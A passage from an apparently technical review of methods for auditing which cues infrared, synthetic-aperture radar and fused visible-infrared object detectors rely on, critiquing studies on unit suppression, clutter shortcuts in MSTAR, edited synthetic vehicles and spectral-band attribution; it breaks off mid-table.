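One reply to these results is that a unit doesn't need a perfect name to be useful, as long as suppressing it has the expected effect. Using a photograph of a blue jay, Stevens and colleagues found a unit in CLIP that seemed to represent blue feathers. When they suppressed it, a classifier changed its answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In DINOv2, suppressing a unit for sand changed the labels of sandy areas to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the labels in the rest of the scene much the same.

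These experiments test whether a unit affects the output, which BlueGlass does not show for its hand unit. However, Stevens and colleagues chose the examples by hand and give no success rate over many units. The examples also do not show what happens after an equally large change in a random direction.

Looking at the image patches where a unit is most active can also mislead people about what the unit represents. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, point out that transformers mix information from the whole image, so the patch where a unit is most active may not contain what activated it. One CLIP unit, which they named "despair", was most active on a patch of floor, but it was responding to spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the picture.

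They found the evidence by making an attribution map for the unit's activation. In an insertion test, the unit's activation recovered faster when they restored patches in order of attribution than in order of the patches' own activations. They also examined the first 100 units at each layer and judged by eye that few in the early layers, but about 14 per cent at layer 22, were most active in the wrong place.

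This could explain some of the low scores Chiaburu and colleagues found, because their method compares a unit's activation in a patch with a description of that same patch. If the cause of the activation is elsewhere in the image, even a correct guess about the unit will predict its activations badly. But 14 per cent of units is too few to explain all the low scores, and the figure comes from a different network.

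Convolutional detectors also mix information from different parts of an image, because their units have wide receptive fields. A unit that is most active on a tank could therefore be responding partly to the track beside it, so the auditor should make an attribution map for the unit before naming the unit.

To conclude that a detector relies on a hot exhaust, an auditor needs to show that a unit in the detector responds when only the exhaust's heat changes, and that switching the unit off weakens the detection. A negative result from one unit is not conclusive. When Klotz and colleagues allowed large groups of units, half of the bird attributes needed up to five units and the rest needed more. Switching off one of five exhaust units may change little because the others still carry the cue, so the auditor should also switch off the whole group.

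### An infrared detector with separated features

A developer can train a detector to keep object and non-object features apart, rather than sorting its features after training. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with the large YOLOv7-L detector in *Disentangle Object and Non-object Infrared Features via Language Guidance*. They split the channels of two feature maps into an "object" half and a "non-object" half and sent only the object half to the detection head. They did not split the coarsest feature map, which is used for large objects.

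A simple program turned each image's labels into a caption giving the number, class and position of the objects. Training then minimised three errors together:

L = L_det + α L_align + β L_separate

The first is the usual detection error. The second is low when the object half matches its own image's caption better than the other captions in the batch. The third is the cosine similarity between the averages of the two halves. The captions are needed only in training, so the finished detector takes only an infrared image as input.

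Liu and colleagues tested the detector on two infrared driving datasets, FLIR and M³FD. They also tried sending the other half, or both halves, to the detection head. The table gives mAP50 in per cent.

| Features sent to the detection head | FLIR | M³FD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard YOLOv7-L, not separated | 84.2 | 78.3 |
| Object half only | 86.1 | 83.7 |
| Non-object half only | 84.6 | 81.7 |
| Both halves | 82.8 | 81.8 |

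The object half alone beat the standard detector by 1.9 points on FLIR and 5.4 on M³FD. Adding the non-object half reduced the gain on M³FD to 3.5 points and left the detector 1.4 points worse than the standard one on FLIR. Liu and colleagues conclude that the non-object features may contain harmful information and that discarding them improves detection.

The third row of the table casts doubt on the names of the two halves. A detector using the "non-object" half did slightly better than the standard one on FLIR and 3.4 points better on M³FD. The undivided map may have helped, but it mainly serves large objects, which make up only about 7 and 11 per cent of the two datasets. The non-object half must therefore still contain considerable information about the objects.

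The separation error does not prevent the two halves from carrying the same information. For example, if a vehicle activates one channel in each half equally, giving averages of (3, 0) and (0, 3), their cosine similarity is zero even though the information is the same. The formula, as Liu and colleagues write it, gives the lowest error at a similarity of −1, where each half is a negative multiple of the other.

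The object half may also contain background cues. Any feature that helps match an image with its caption lowers the alignment error, so if cars are always on roads, a feature for roads helps identify captions that mention cars. In example images, the object half was most active on the labelled objects and the other half on the background, but the location of the activity doesn't show what caused it.

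For these reasons, the results provide little evidence about what an ordinary infrared detector relies on. They show that this kind of training can improve accuracy on two sets of driving images. The gain is consistent with background features harming a standard YOLOv7, but the extra guidance that captions gave the new detector in training could explain it by itself. Caption matching without the separation error already reached 85.7 per cent on FLIR and 82.9 on M³FD. Liu and colleagues also used a single random seed, so differences as small as the 0.4 points between the standard detector and the non-object half on FLIR may be due to chance.

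To learn about the standard detector, an auditor would have to find its background features and switch them off without retraining it. Even a perfect separation of object and background features would not show whether the detector relies on the BTR70's hot exhaust or its wheel arch, because both would be object features.

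## Changing a suspected cue to confirm it

If an auditor suspects that a detector mistakes an SUV for a BTR70 because of the SUV's hot bonnet, the most direct test is to edit the image so that only the bonnet looks cooler, then run the detector again. A deliberate change to one cue is called an intervention. Attribution maps and probes often leave several explanations possible, because the hot bonnet is also the front of the vehicle and sits above a wheel, and the detector could be relying on any of these cues. An intervention can distinguish between them if the auditor can change one cue without changing the others.

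### How to set up the test

1. State the cue and the output it should affect. "A bright patch at one end of the vehicle raises the BTR70 score" is testable, but "the detector looks at the bonnet" is not.
2. Write down the expected result before running anything. Here, the raw BTR70 score of the same candidate box should fall.
3. Change only the cue. Working on the 8-bit image, after gain control, the auditor lowers the bonnet to the grey level of the doors and keeps its outline and noise.
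4. Make a control change of the same size elsewhere, with the same number of pixels and grey levels.
5. Compare the two over many separate videos.

effect of the cue = drop after the cue edit − drop after the control edit

Suppose the raw BTR70 score is 2.0. It falls to 0.5 when the auditor cools the bonnet and to 1.6 when the auditor cools an equal patch on the doors. The drops are 1.5 and 0.4, so 1.1 of the first drop comes from cooling the bonnet in particular rather than from editing the vehicle in general.

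The control edit may itself affect the detector. If the bonnet is at grey level 200 and the doors at 150, lowering the bonnet by 50 makes the body uniform, but lowering part of the doors by 50 creates a cold patch that could be a cue. A second control that brightens the doors by 50 would help, as would one that cuts out the bonnet and pastes it back unchanged. The pasted bonnet should have no effect unless the editing leaves visible seams.

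Cooling a vehicle's hot bonnet tests whether detection depends on that cue, and adding a hot patch to a vehicle without one tests whether the cue is enough to raise the score. Both tests are worth doing because removal alone can miss a cue when the detector can use another in its place.

If the cue edit had a bigger effect than the control in at least 16 of a vehicle's 18 mid-wave DSIAC videos, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because it would produce such a result only about once in 1,500 attempts.

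All this assumes that the auditor edits the test images and leaves the detector unchanged. Some researchers edit the training images instead and train a new detector, which may not use the same cues as the old one.

### Editing synthetic vehicles for DSIAC

Mital and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on military infrared images, using edited training images. They trained the smallest YOLOv8 model on 9,000 real night-time mid-wave frames that showed vehicles roughly end-on, and tested it on frames that showed them roughly side-on. To supply the missing views, they made 9,000 synthetic images from 3D models in the Unity game engine. They adjusted the emission and reflection of each surface by hand until the grey levels roughly matched the real frames, then blurred the images to imitate diffraction in the camera.

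Adding the synthetic images raised mAP50 from 90.0 to 94.6 per cent. The detector mistook the background for a vehicle less often, and the average SHAP value inside the box rose from 39 to 54 per cent. But it confused some vehicles with each other more often. Across four training runs, it mistook an SUV for a BTR70 an average of 57 times per run, and a ZSU23-4 for one an average of 66 times.

To find the cause, Mital and colleagues grouped the images by the direction the vehicle was facing, in steps of 5 degrees, and made average SHAP maps using 1,000 masked copies of each image. For each pixel, they counted how many of 50 confident detections had a contribution there above 40 per cent of that image's highest. They then hid the pixels with less than half the highest count.

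They compared three such maps: one for SUVs the detector labelled correctly, one for correctly labelled BTR70s, and one for SUVs labelled as BTR70s. They called a region a common feature if it was important in both of the last two maps and looked similar in the images, and a unique feature if it was important only for correctly labelled SUVs. The SUV's hot bonnet appeared to be a common feature, because it was in about the same place as the hot exhaust of a BTR70 facing the other way. The SUV's side and rear were unique features. For the ZSU23-4, the common feature was a hot engine panel at the back.

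Mital and colleagues then made two edits to the 3D models and retrained the detector after each.

- **SUV.** They made the surface less smooth. This removed reflections that had given the synthetic body bright-to-dark gradients, which the real one lacked.
- **ZSU23-4.** They made the hot engine panel much darker than in real images.

The table gives mAP50 in per cent for three sizes of YOLOv8.

| Synthetic images added | Nano | Small | Extra large |
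|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | – | – |
| Unedited | 94.6 | 95.6 | 89.6 |
| SUV edited | 95.7 | 96.4 | 91.6 |
| ZSU23-4 edited | 95.7 | 95.8 | 89.9 |
| Both edited | 96.1 | 96.4 | 90.7 |

The SUV edit cut the number of SUVs that the nano model labelled as BTR70s from 57 to 24. Two standard training methods that focus on difficult examples did not help, scoring 94.4 and 94.5 per cent.

### What the DSIAC edits prove

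Mital and colleagues justify their edits with a toy model of a classifier that chooses between two classes. Each feature *i* is present in an image to some degree φᵢ, and the score for a class is the sum of wᵢφᵢ. Training gives each feature this weight:

wᵢ ∝ average φᵢ in this class − average φᵢ in the other class

The SUV edit fits this model. Making the synthetic SUV's body more like the real one strengthens a feature that BTR70s lack, so the feature gains weight and the detector should misclassify fewer SUVs as BTR70s.

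For the ZSU23-4, however, the formula predicts the opposite of what happened. Suppose hot patches average 0.8 in both classes, and the radar dish averages 0.6 in ZSU23-4 images and 0.1 in BTR70 images. The hot patch then has zero weight, and the dish has a weight of 0.5 towards "ZSU23-4". A real ZSU23-4 with a hot engine (0.8) and a faint dish (0.3) scores 0.15 for its own class and −0.15 for BTR70, so the classifier would classify it correctly.

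If half the ZSU23-4 training images have no hot patch, the class average falls to 0.4 and the patch has a weight of −0.4. The same vehicle then scores −0.32 + 0.15 = −0.17 for its own class and +0.17 for BTR70. The edit has trained the classifier to associate hot patches with BTR70s, even though real ZSU23-4s still have them.

Errors of this kind fell in the experiment. A real network, unlike the toy model, can learn new features from edited images, so the darkened panel may plausibly have pushed the detector towards using other parts of the vehicle. But that explanation means the toy model can't be used to argue that the result confirms the cue.

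There are other reasons for caution. The SUV edit did not change the suspected cue, because the bonnet stayed hot. The ZSU23-4 edit did change it, but errors also fell substantially on the side of the vehicle that Mital and colleagues had not modified, which they attributed to subtle changes in high-level features. In the two larger models, the ZSU23-4 edit added only 0.2 and 0.3 points, and combining it with the SUV edit was no better than the SUV edit alone. This may be partly because the edits were designed for the nano model. The main text and supplement also disagree about which BTR70 views match the confused vehicles.

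In a test reported in the supplement, an even mix of real and synthetic frames beat real frames alone with the total held at 9,000 images, so the first improvement was not simply due to having more images. But the study has no control edit, such as darkening an equally large patch at the front of the ZSU23-4. That might have helped as much, just by making the training images more varied.

The study is therefore good evidence that attribution maps can guide improvements to a detector, but only indirect evidence that hot patches caused the confusion. Mital and colleagues could have tested the cause directly, without retraining. They could have taken the detector trained on unedited synthetic images, edited the real SUV images it got wrong so that the bonnet looked cooler, and counted how many it then labelled correctly. As a control, they could have made the same edit to an equal patch on the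 doors.

### Radar classifiers that recognise the ground

The best-measured shortcut in defence imagery comes from radar. Synthetic aperture radar uses radar echoes to build a picture of the ground. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, and the surrounding ground is called clutter. The standard test collection is MSTAR, which US defence researchers recorded in the 1990s. It has ten types of vehicle, each at the centre of a small image, so a network only has to name the type, not draw a box around the vehicle. Networks are usually trained on images taken from 17 degrees above the horizontal and tested on images from 15 degrees, where they get about 99 per cent right.

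Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, traces warnings about clutter in MSTAR back to 2004 and repeats the basic test with a modern network. He blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every 128 by 128 image, in both training and testing, leaving only a frame 16 pixels wide. The network still identified 73.3 per cent of the missing vehicles, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Some shadow tips may have reached the frame, since a vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a radar shadow about nine metres long at this angle, but the result leaves little doubt that the clutter differs between classes. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, point out that although all the scenes are flat grassland, the height, density and moisture of the vegetation affect the echoes.

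A network trained only on clutter must use clutter, but one trained on whole images could use the vehicle instead. The vehicle alone is also enough, since Shaya cites a 2018 study by Heiligers and Huizing that reached 97.2 per cent with everything except the vehicle removed. Finding out which of the two a network trained on whole images uses requires testing that network without retraining it.

In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network on whole MSTAR images, then blacked out different regions of the test images.

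| Visible in the test image | Correct |
|---|---|
| Everything | 98% |
| Vehicle and clutter | 65% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% |
| Vehicle only | 34% |
| Clutter only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Hiding the clutter reduced accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle. But this network got only 34 per cent right from the vehicle alone, while the network trained on vehicle-only images got 97.2 per cent. Much of the drop may therefore come from the black areas, which the first network had not seen in training. Belloni and colleagues suggest filling the hidden regions with values that resemble clutter instead of black.

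The results also varied widely by class. The network recognised 99 per cent of ZSU anti-aircraft guns from the vehicle alone, and 70 per cent of BTR70s from the clutter alone. It labelled 97 per cent of ZIL trucks correctly from clutter, but Belloni and colleagues suspect that "ZIL" may be its default label for uncertain cases. Radar echoes can also bounce between a vehicle and the ground, so the clutter beside a vehicle may carry information about its shape.

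Li and colleagues divided the score among the regions with Shapley values. In eight networks, clutter's share ran from 27 to 50 per cent. They then changed a single property of the clutter, its brightness relative to the vehicle:

ratio in decibels = 20 log₁₀ (average vehicle brightness / average clutter brightness)

In MSTAR, the ratio of target brightness to clutter brightness differs between classes, and the differences are similar in the training and test images. Li and colleagues scaled the clutter in each image to give a random ratio between 11 and 14 decibels, leaving the clutter's texture unchanged. For example, lowering the ratio from 17 decibels to 11 means doubling the brightness of the clutter. Clutter's share of the score fell, which is good evidence that relative brightness was one of the cues. The share remained high in networks with many parameters, and Li and colleagues attribute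 what remained to texture.

This is a cleaner intervention than brightening the background alone, which also makes the vehicle harder to see. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) reports that accuracy falls steadily as the background gets stronger, but accuracy could also fall for a network that does not rely on clutter.

### The study that found no role for clutter

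Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth (2022), in *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP*, reached the opposite conclusion, that a network trained on MSTAR used only the vehicle and not the clutter. They examined the network with Grad-CAM heatmaps, SHAP, and LIME, a masking method closely related to SHAP.

Networks differ, so this could be true of theirs. It would be unusual, though, since clutter had a share of at least 27 per cent in all eight of Li and colleagues' networks. Heiligers and Huizing also got the opposite result with Grad-CAM, finding that a network with 97.6 per cent accuracy relied on clutter for six of the ten classes.

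Heatmaps are unlikely to settle the matter. In *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues applied nine attribution methods to six networks on a similar radar collection. One method produced maps that seemed faithful for all six networks, but another did so for only two. Bauer and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions about shadows from methods that use a black image as a baseline, because a shadow is already nearly black. The same problem affects clutter to a lesser degree. If a vehicle is 12 decibels brighter than the clutter, its average pixel is four times as bright, so a black baseline can give it four times the attribution even if the network is equally sensitive to both.

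Swapping the clutter would be a much better test. Using Panati and colleagues' network, a researcher could keep each vehicle and its shadow and paste in clutter from another image of the same class, then repeat this with clutter from a different class at the same average brightness. Accuracy should be the same both times unless the network uses clutter, in which case accuracy should be lower with clutter from the different class, and the network should assign many of the misclassified vehicles to that class. Shaya cites work by Geng and colleagues in which accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 per cent when they swapped the clutter in test images. This is probably the strongest evidence that ordinary MSTAR networks use clutter, although a same-class swap is needed to tell how much of the fall comes from the pasting itself.

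Researchers can also test Grad-CAM heatmaps on a network known to use the background. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) trained such a network after adding a different noise pattern to the clutter of each MSTAR class and leaving the vehicles unchanged. The network scored 99.86 per cent on test images with the patterns but 82.18 per cent on the originals. If Grad-CAM highlighted only the vehicle for this network too, its heatmaps would not be evidence that other networks ignore clutter.

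Shaya's tests on ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection covering 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, show roughly how much the shortcut harms performance. Shaya trained three networks on two simple scenes: one on whole images, one on images with an 80-pixel square around the vehicle blacked out, and one on only the contents of that square.

| Network's input | Correct, training scenes | Correct, new scenes |
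|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In the new scenes, the network given the background outside the square was eight points less accurate than the network given only the square. Both inputs included the vehicle, so the first network must have learned something from that background that lowered its accuracy. But the background outside the square explains only a small part of the drop, since the other network's accuracy also fell, by 64 points. The square itself is mostly ground and shadow, because the typical vehicle's box is only 45 pixels wide.

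Shaya also argues that SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images, relies more on the background than a network first trained on photographs. With the vehicles removed from MSTAR, SARATR-X scored 79.2 per cent and the other network 73.3 per cent. But both had been retrained on images without vehicles, so the comparison shows that SARATR-X can get more information from clutter, but not that it does so when a vehicle is present.

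No one appears to have published the same tests for DSIAC, though they would be easy to run and the background could also reveal the class there.

### Blurring, adding noise and reducing contrast

An auditor can also degrade the whole image in steps, instead of editing one cue, and track how the score and the attribution map change. A guide to the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) demonstrates this with XAITK-Saliency on 26 visible-light drone images. It uses five levels of blur and five levels of salt noise, which turns random pixels white. At each level, the software calculates mAP50 and makes D-RISE maps of the detections.

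Overall accuracy fell sharply as the blur and noise increased. For one object that the guide examines more closely, blur hardly affected the confidence score, and the map became more concentrated on the object. Noise lowered the confidence score and moved the map's bright areas to unrelated parts of the image. The guide interprets this as the model shifting its attention.

One object is weak evidence, and this one wasn't typical. At the strongest blur, the detector found nothing in six of the 26 images, compared with three at the strongest noise. The maps are also doubtful because each used only 150 masks. When the detection is weak, so few masks can leave bright areas in random places, which would look just like a shift in attention. The fill is also wrong, because the code multiplies the intended grey level of about 95 by 255 and stores the result in 8 bits, which turns it into about 160.

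For an infrared detector, these tests are most useful if the auditor first works out what each suspected cue predicts.

| Edit | If it relies on the exhaust | If it relies on the outline | If it relies on the surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool the exhaust to match the hull | Score falls | Little change | Little change |
| Fade the hull into the ground but keep the exhaust | Little change | Score falls | Little change |
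| Blur the vehicle | Score falls | Score falls | Little change |
| Replace the ground with other ground of the same brightness | Little change | Little change | Score falls |

Blur is a poor way to tell an exhaust from an outline. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels softens the edges of a hull 30 pixels by 12, but it also removes about 70 per cent of the extra brightness at the centre of an exhaust 3 pixels across. Fading is more selective:

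new grey level = ground + *c* × (old grey level − ground)

Lowering *c* from 1 to 0 over the hull simulates thermal crossover with the engine running, and lowering it over the whole vehicle simulates crossover with a cold engine. Salt noise is harder to interpret in infrared because each white pixel looks like a small hot object.

*On Thin Ice* shows how easy it is to read too much into a blur test. When the seals in 76 aerial photographs were edited, masking them removed 97 per cent of the detections, replacing them with noise removed 80 per cent, and blurring them removed only 21 per cent. The paper concludes that the detector relied on intact body contours and coherent patterns. But the results fit a detector that responds to dark blobs at least as well, because a blurred seal is still a dark blob on pale ice, and the detector sometimes detected patches of black ice as seals. The paper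 also warns that such edits can mix up the loss of real evidence with the effects of an unnatural image.

### Shape and texture in thermal images

In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whether image classifiers rely more on shape or texture by giving them pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Networks trained on everyday photographs mostly classified the pictures by texture, a tendency that became known as texture bias.

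Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, argue that the test was unbalanced because the texture covered the whole picture, including the background, while the shape took up only part of it. They repeated the test on a standard network, changing only the pictures. With the original pictures, 78.6 per cent of the network's shape-or-texture choices followed the texture. This fell to 33.7 per cent when they masked the background, and to 10.9 per cent when they also shrank the object to a quarter of its size, although in more than half of those smaller-object pictures the network's answer matched neither the shape nor the texture.

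In a separate experiment with simple coloured, patterned and geometric figures, networks preferred whichever feature covered more pixels. Swapping the sizes reversed the preference. The same network can therefore appear to have a shape bias or a texture bias depending on the test images, so an auditor should report how many pixels each cue covers.

In DSIAC images, the amount of texture relative to outline depends on distance, because texture fills the vehicle's area and the outline only follows its edge. For the average vehicle box, the area in pixels is 8.5 times the perimeter at 1,000 metres but only 1.6 times at 5,000 metres. If Wolff and Wolff's finding carries over to infrared, a detector could depend mainly on texture at short range and on outline at long range.

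"Texture" also means something different in a thermal image. In a photograph, it is mostly a lasting property of a material, such as fur or camouflage paint. In a thermal image, it is the pattern of bright and dark areas across the vehicle, which depends on emissivity and on which parts are hot. Much of this pattern disappears when the engine cools, so a thermal detector with a texture bias might fail on parked vehicles. Physical attacks that hide an object from infrared detectors by altering its heat pattern are further evidence that detectors can depend on such patterns.

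An auditor could adapt the test by putting a BTR70's heat pattern inside an SUV's outline, and an SUV's heat pattern inside a BTR70's outline, with the same average brightness and real ground behind both. A flat grey silhouette of each vehicle would test the outline alone. Shuffling small patches within the outline would test whether the position of the hot spots matters or only their presence. Mital and colleagues' SUV edit was in effect a texture edit, since it changed the body's shading but not its outline. It reduced the errors, so surface pattern may matter to that detector, but neither this edit nor their other one had a control.

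### Where interventions fall short

A detector may react to an edited image because the image is unrealistic. With synthetic vehicles, the auditor can check this by comparing a real frame with an unedited synthetic copy of the same view. If the detector's score differs more between the real frame and the unedited copy than between the unedited and edited copies, the effect of the edit may not carry over to real images. Mital and colleagues found that a training set with 5 per cent real and 95 per cent synthetic images worked about as well as an entirely real one of the same size. This gives some support for using synthetic images, but theirs included the side views used in the test and the real ones didn't, which could have made up for a lack of realism.

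Some cues can't be changed separately on a real vehicle. A running engine, for example, heats the exhaust, the engine deck and part of the hull together. An auditor can edit an image so that only the exhaust looks cold, but no real vehicle looks like that. The auditor can also film the same vehicle from the same place with the engine cold and then running, but these real images can't separate the effect of one hot part from another. Because each test avoids the other's weakness, the evidence for a cue that passes both is fairly strong. If the detector combines visible and infrared images, the auditor also has to keep the edit consistent across both, which is different from removing a whole spectral band.

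Cues that nobody has thought of are the hardest to test. Shaya found a small leak of class information in ATRNet-STAR only by looking for it. The vehicle is not always at the centre of the image, so Shaya tested whether its position alone could reveal the class. A network given only the vehicle's position, marked by a black square, and no radar image got 5.2 per cent right, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

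Broad edits can reveal a cue that nobody has identified yet. With DSIAC, an auditor could cut each vehicle out of its video and paste it into the videos of the other seven, matching its contrast with the ground. If the detector's output changes with the video, the detector is using something in the background. The auditor can then swap smaller regions of the background to locate the cue. This test would miss an unknown cue on the vehicle itself, because the cue moves with the vehicle to the new video.

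## Finding which spectral band a detector depends on

A fused detector takes a visible and an infrared image of the same scene, so the cue behind a detection may be in either image or in their combination. The bands fail at different times. The visible image is nearly useless on a dark night, and a parked vehicle's infrared contrast disappears at thermal crossover. An auditor can't tell from good accuracy on clear pairs of images which of these failures the detector can handle. To find out, they have to remove one band and measure how accurate the detector still is.

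### Removing, averaging or swapping a band

The auditor replaces the infrared image, leaves the visible image unchanged, and records the raw score of the same candidate box. The auditor then repeats the test, replacing the visible image and leaving the infrared image unchanged. The result depends on what is used as the replacement.

Filling the infrared image with zeros is simplest, but black represents cold, not missing data. Filling it with its average grey level is less extreme. *Modality-Decoupled RGB-Thermal Object Detector via Query Fusion* (2026) describes a similar test, which reduces one band's contrast to zero. A flat image imitates a failed sensor fairly well. It is a poor imitation of thermal crossover because the ground, road and horizon may still be visible then, and gain control stretches any remaining contrast.

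The third option is to swap in the infrared image from another scene. The perceptual score measures the relative loss of accuracy:

perceptual score = (accuracy with true pairs − accuracy with swapped band) / accuracy with true pairs

If swapping the infrared images lowers accuracy from 0.92 to 0.69, the infrared score is 0.25. Each image is now realistic, but the two images in a pair can conflict, for example when the infrared image shows a truck where the visible one shows bare ground.

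The score also depends on the choice of donor scene. Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, recommend separate scores for donors of the same class and of a different class, because averaging them hides the difference. Suppose accuracy is 0.90 with true pairs, 0.90 with same-class donors and 0.30 with different-class donors. An even mix gives a score of 0.33, but the different-class donors alone give 0.67. For a detector, the donor's vehicle must also be in the same place. Using a donor frame of the same terrain without a vehicle measures only how much the vehicle's own infrared signature contributes.

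*Impact of architecture on robustness and interpretability of multispectral deep neural networks* (Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues, 2023) applies the perceptual score to networks that sort aircraft in colour and near-infrared satellite images into five civil and military types. Near-infrared light, here from 0.86 to 1.04 micrometres, is reflected sunlight, so these results do not concern thermal imagery. An early-fusion network stacked the bands as four channels of one image. A late-fusion network processed the colour and near-infrared images in separate branches and joined the results just before the final layers.

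Early-fusion networks, late-fusion networks and networks given only colour or only near-infrared all scored between 91.8 and 92.5 per cent. But the early-fusion networks relied more on colour, and the late-fusion ones more on near-infrared. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that this is because colour fills three of the four input channels in early fusion, while each input supplies half of the final features in late fusion. Their second experiment, on labelling the ground in satellite images, doesn't fit that explanation, because the late-fusion network relied even less on near-infrared than the early-fusion one. However, they trained only one network of each design in that experiment.

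They also added blur, noise and simulated weather to one input at a time. The late-fusion aircraft networks lost about as much accuracy whichever input was damaged, so this test did not confirm the greater reliance on near-infrared. A network may respond differently to damaging an image, which leaves some of its information in place, than to swapping it, which supplies false information.

### Splitting a score between two bands

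Removing one band at a time gives misleading results when the bands interact. Shapley values, which share out a score by averaging over the orders in which its inputs could appear, need only four runs for two bands. With *v* for the score, the infrared share is:

φ(infrared) = ½ [ v(both) − v(visible only) + v(infrared only) − v(neither) ]

The visible share has the same form with the bands exchanged. The interaction is what the two bands add together beyond what they add separately:

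interaction = v(both) − v(visible only) − v(infrared only) + v(neither)

The table applies these formulas to three imaginary detectors that each give a tank a score of 0.90.

| | Either band is enough | Bands add up | Both bands needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with both bands | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Score with visible only | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Score with infrared only | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
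| Score with neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Drop when infrared is removed | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Drop when visible is removed | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| **Infrared Shapley value** | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **Visible Shapley value** | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| **Interaction** | −0.70 | 0 | 0.80 |

Removing either band barely lowers the first detector's score, so neither seems to matter, although either one can produce a strong detection by itself. For the third detector, the drops from removing each band add up to 1.65, almost twice the bands' total contribution of 0.85. Shapley values always add up to the total contribution, but they are identical for all three detectors, which would behave very differently in use. If one camera broke, the first detector would still find the tank, but the third would lose it. An auditor should therefore report the interaction between the bands as well as the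 Shapley values, or report all four scores.

The interaction also depends on whether the auditor uses the raw score or the confidence. Suppose the raw score is −3 with neither band, 1 with either band alone and 5 with both. The interaction is 5 − 1 − 1 − 3 = 0, so the bands' effects add up. The squashing function turns these scores into confidences of 0.05, 0.73 and 0.99, and the interaction becomes about −0.42, which looks like redundancy. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026), a medical study, uses the network's raw output for a similar reason. It also checks its results with three replacements for a missing input: the average, a random swap and zeros.

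The score with neither band may also be unreliable, because a detector's response to two blank images can depend on chance details of its training. For classifiers, Hu and colleagues replace this score with the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. Most of a detector's candidate boxes contain no object, so the nearest equivalent is a confidence of zero.

Shares can also vary between images, so *Enhancing multimodal cooperation via sample-level modality valuation* (2023) calculates them separately for each example. An infrared share of 50 per cent over a whole test set could be the average of 90 per cent at night and 10 per cent by day. The auditor should at least calculate separate shares for day, night and thermal crossover.

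Developers can also monitor the balance between bands during training. *Modality Dominance-Aware Optimization for Embodied RGB-Infrared Perception* (2026) combines a measure of how varied each band's features are with a measure of how much small changes to those features affect the detection error, although only the second is evidence that the detector relies on the band.

### Attribution maps in four bands

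Bayer, Münch and Arens (2021) compared attribution maps across spectral bands in *A Comparison of Deep Saliency Map Generators on Multispectral Data*. They used images of a university campus, taken by day and night with visible, near-infrared, mid-infrared (MWIR) and far-infrared (LWIR) cameras. The labelled objects included people, cars and bicycles. They trained a separate EfficientDet-D0 detector for each band and a fifth on a mix of visible and mid-infrared images. The fifth detector received one image at a time, so the study did not test a fused detector.

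For the highest-scoring box in each test image, they made maps with Grad-CAM, RISE and SIDU. RISE, the random-masking method behind D-RISE, used 500 masks. SIDU uses the network's own feature maps as masks and cannot explain a particular class. The table gives the average deletion area (lower is better) followed by the insertion area (higher is better).

| Training images | Grad-CAM | RISE | SIDU |
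|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.22 / 0.30 | 0.13 / 0.34 | 0.11 / 0.38 |
| Near-infrared | 0.23 / 0.34 | 0.12 / 0.34 | 0.10 / 0.38 |
| Mid-infrared | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.15 / 0.54 | 0.13 / 0.58 |
| Far-infrared | 0.53 / 0.52 | 0.17 / 0.61 | 0.15 / 0.61 |
| Visible and mid-infrared | 0.60 / 0.53 | 0.25 / 0.64 | 0.20 / 0.67 |

The maps were more diffuse in visible images than in infrared ones. After the mixed training, the RISE maps shrank and followed the object's shape more closely, and the SIDU maps shrank a little. Bayer and colleagues conclude that mixed training produces more focused maps. However, their Grad-CAM maps grew, and the deletion areas got worse for all three methods.

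The insertion and deletion areas both depend on the starting score, so differences in confidence could explain much of the table. Both areas rise from near-infrared to far-infrared for every method. Dividing the insertion area by the deletion area roughly cancels the effect of the starting score. For RISE, this ratio is 2.6 for visible images, 3.6 for mid-infrared and 2.6 after mixed training, so the more focused maps were not clearly more faithful. The mixed detector was also trained on more images than either single-band detector, and the near- and mid-infrared cameras had about half the resolution of the others in each direction.

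Even without these problems, a tight map in one band would not show how much a fused detector relies on that band. The auditor could measure this reliance by masking regions of the two images independently, which would also show whether the visible outline and the infrared hot spot contribute separately.

### Fused detectors that need a heat signature

Collections of paired colour and thermal driving images contain a strong shortcut. Pedestrians are usually visible in both images by day, and often only in the thermal image at night. Almost none are visible only in the colour image, so a detector can learn that anything without a heat signature is not a person. *Causal Mode Multiplexer* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with ROTX-MP, a new set of 1,000 image pairs in which the person is visible in the colour (RGB) image but not in the thermal one.

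In 737 pairs, the people are behind window glass, which blocks long-wave infrared. The other 263 show both ordinarily dressed people and people in heat-insulating clothing, such as firefighters' gear. The table gives the average precision, in per cent, of detectors trained on ordinary pairs from the FLIR driving dataset.

| Detector | FLIR test images | ROTX-MP |
|---|---|---|
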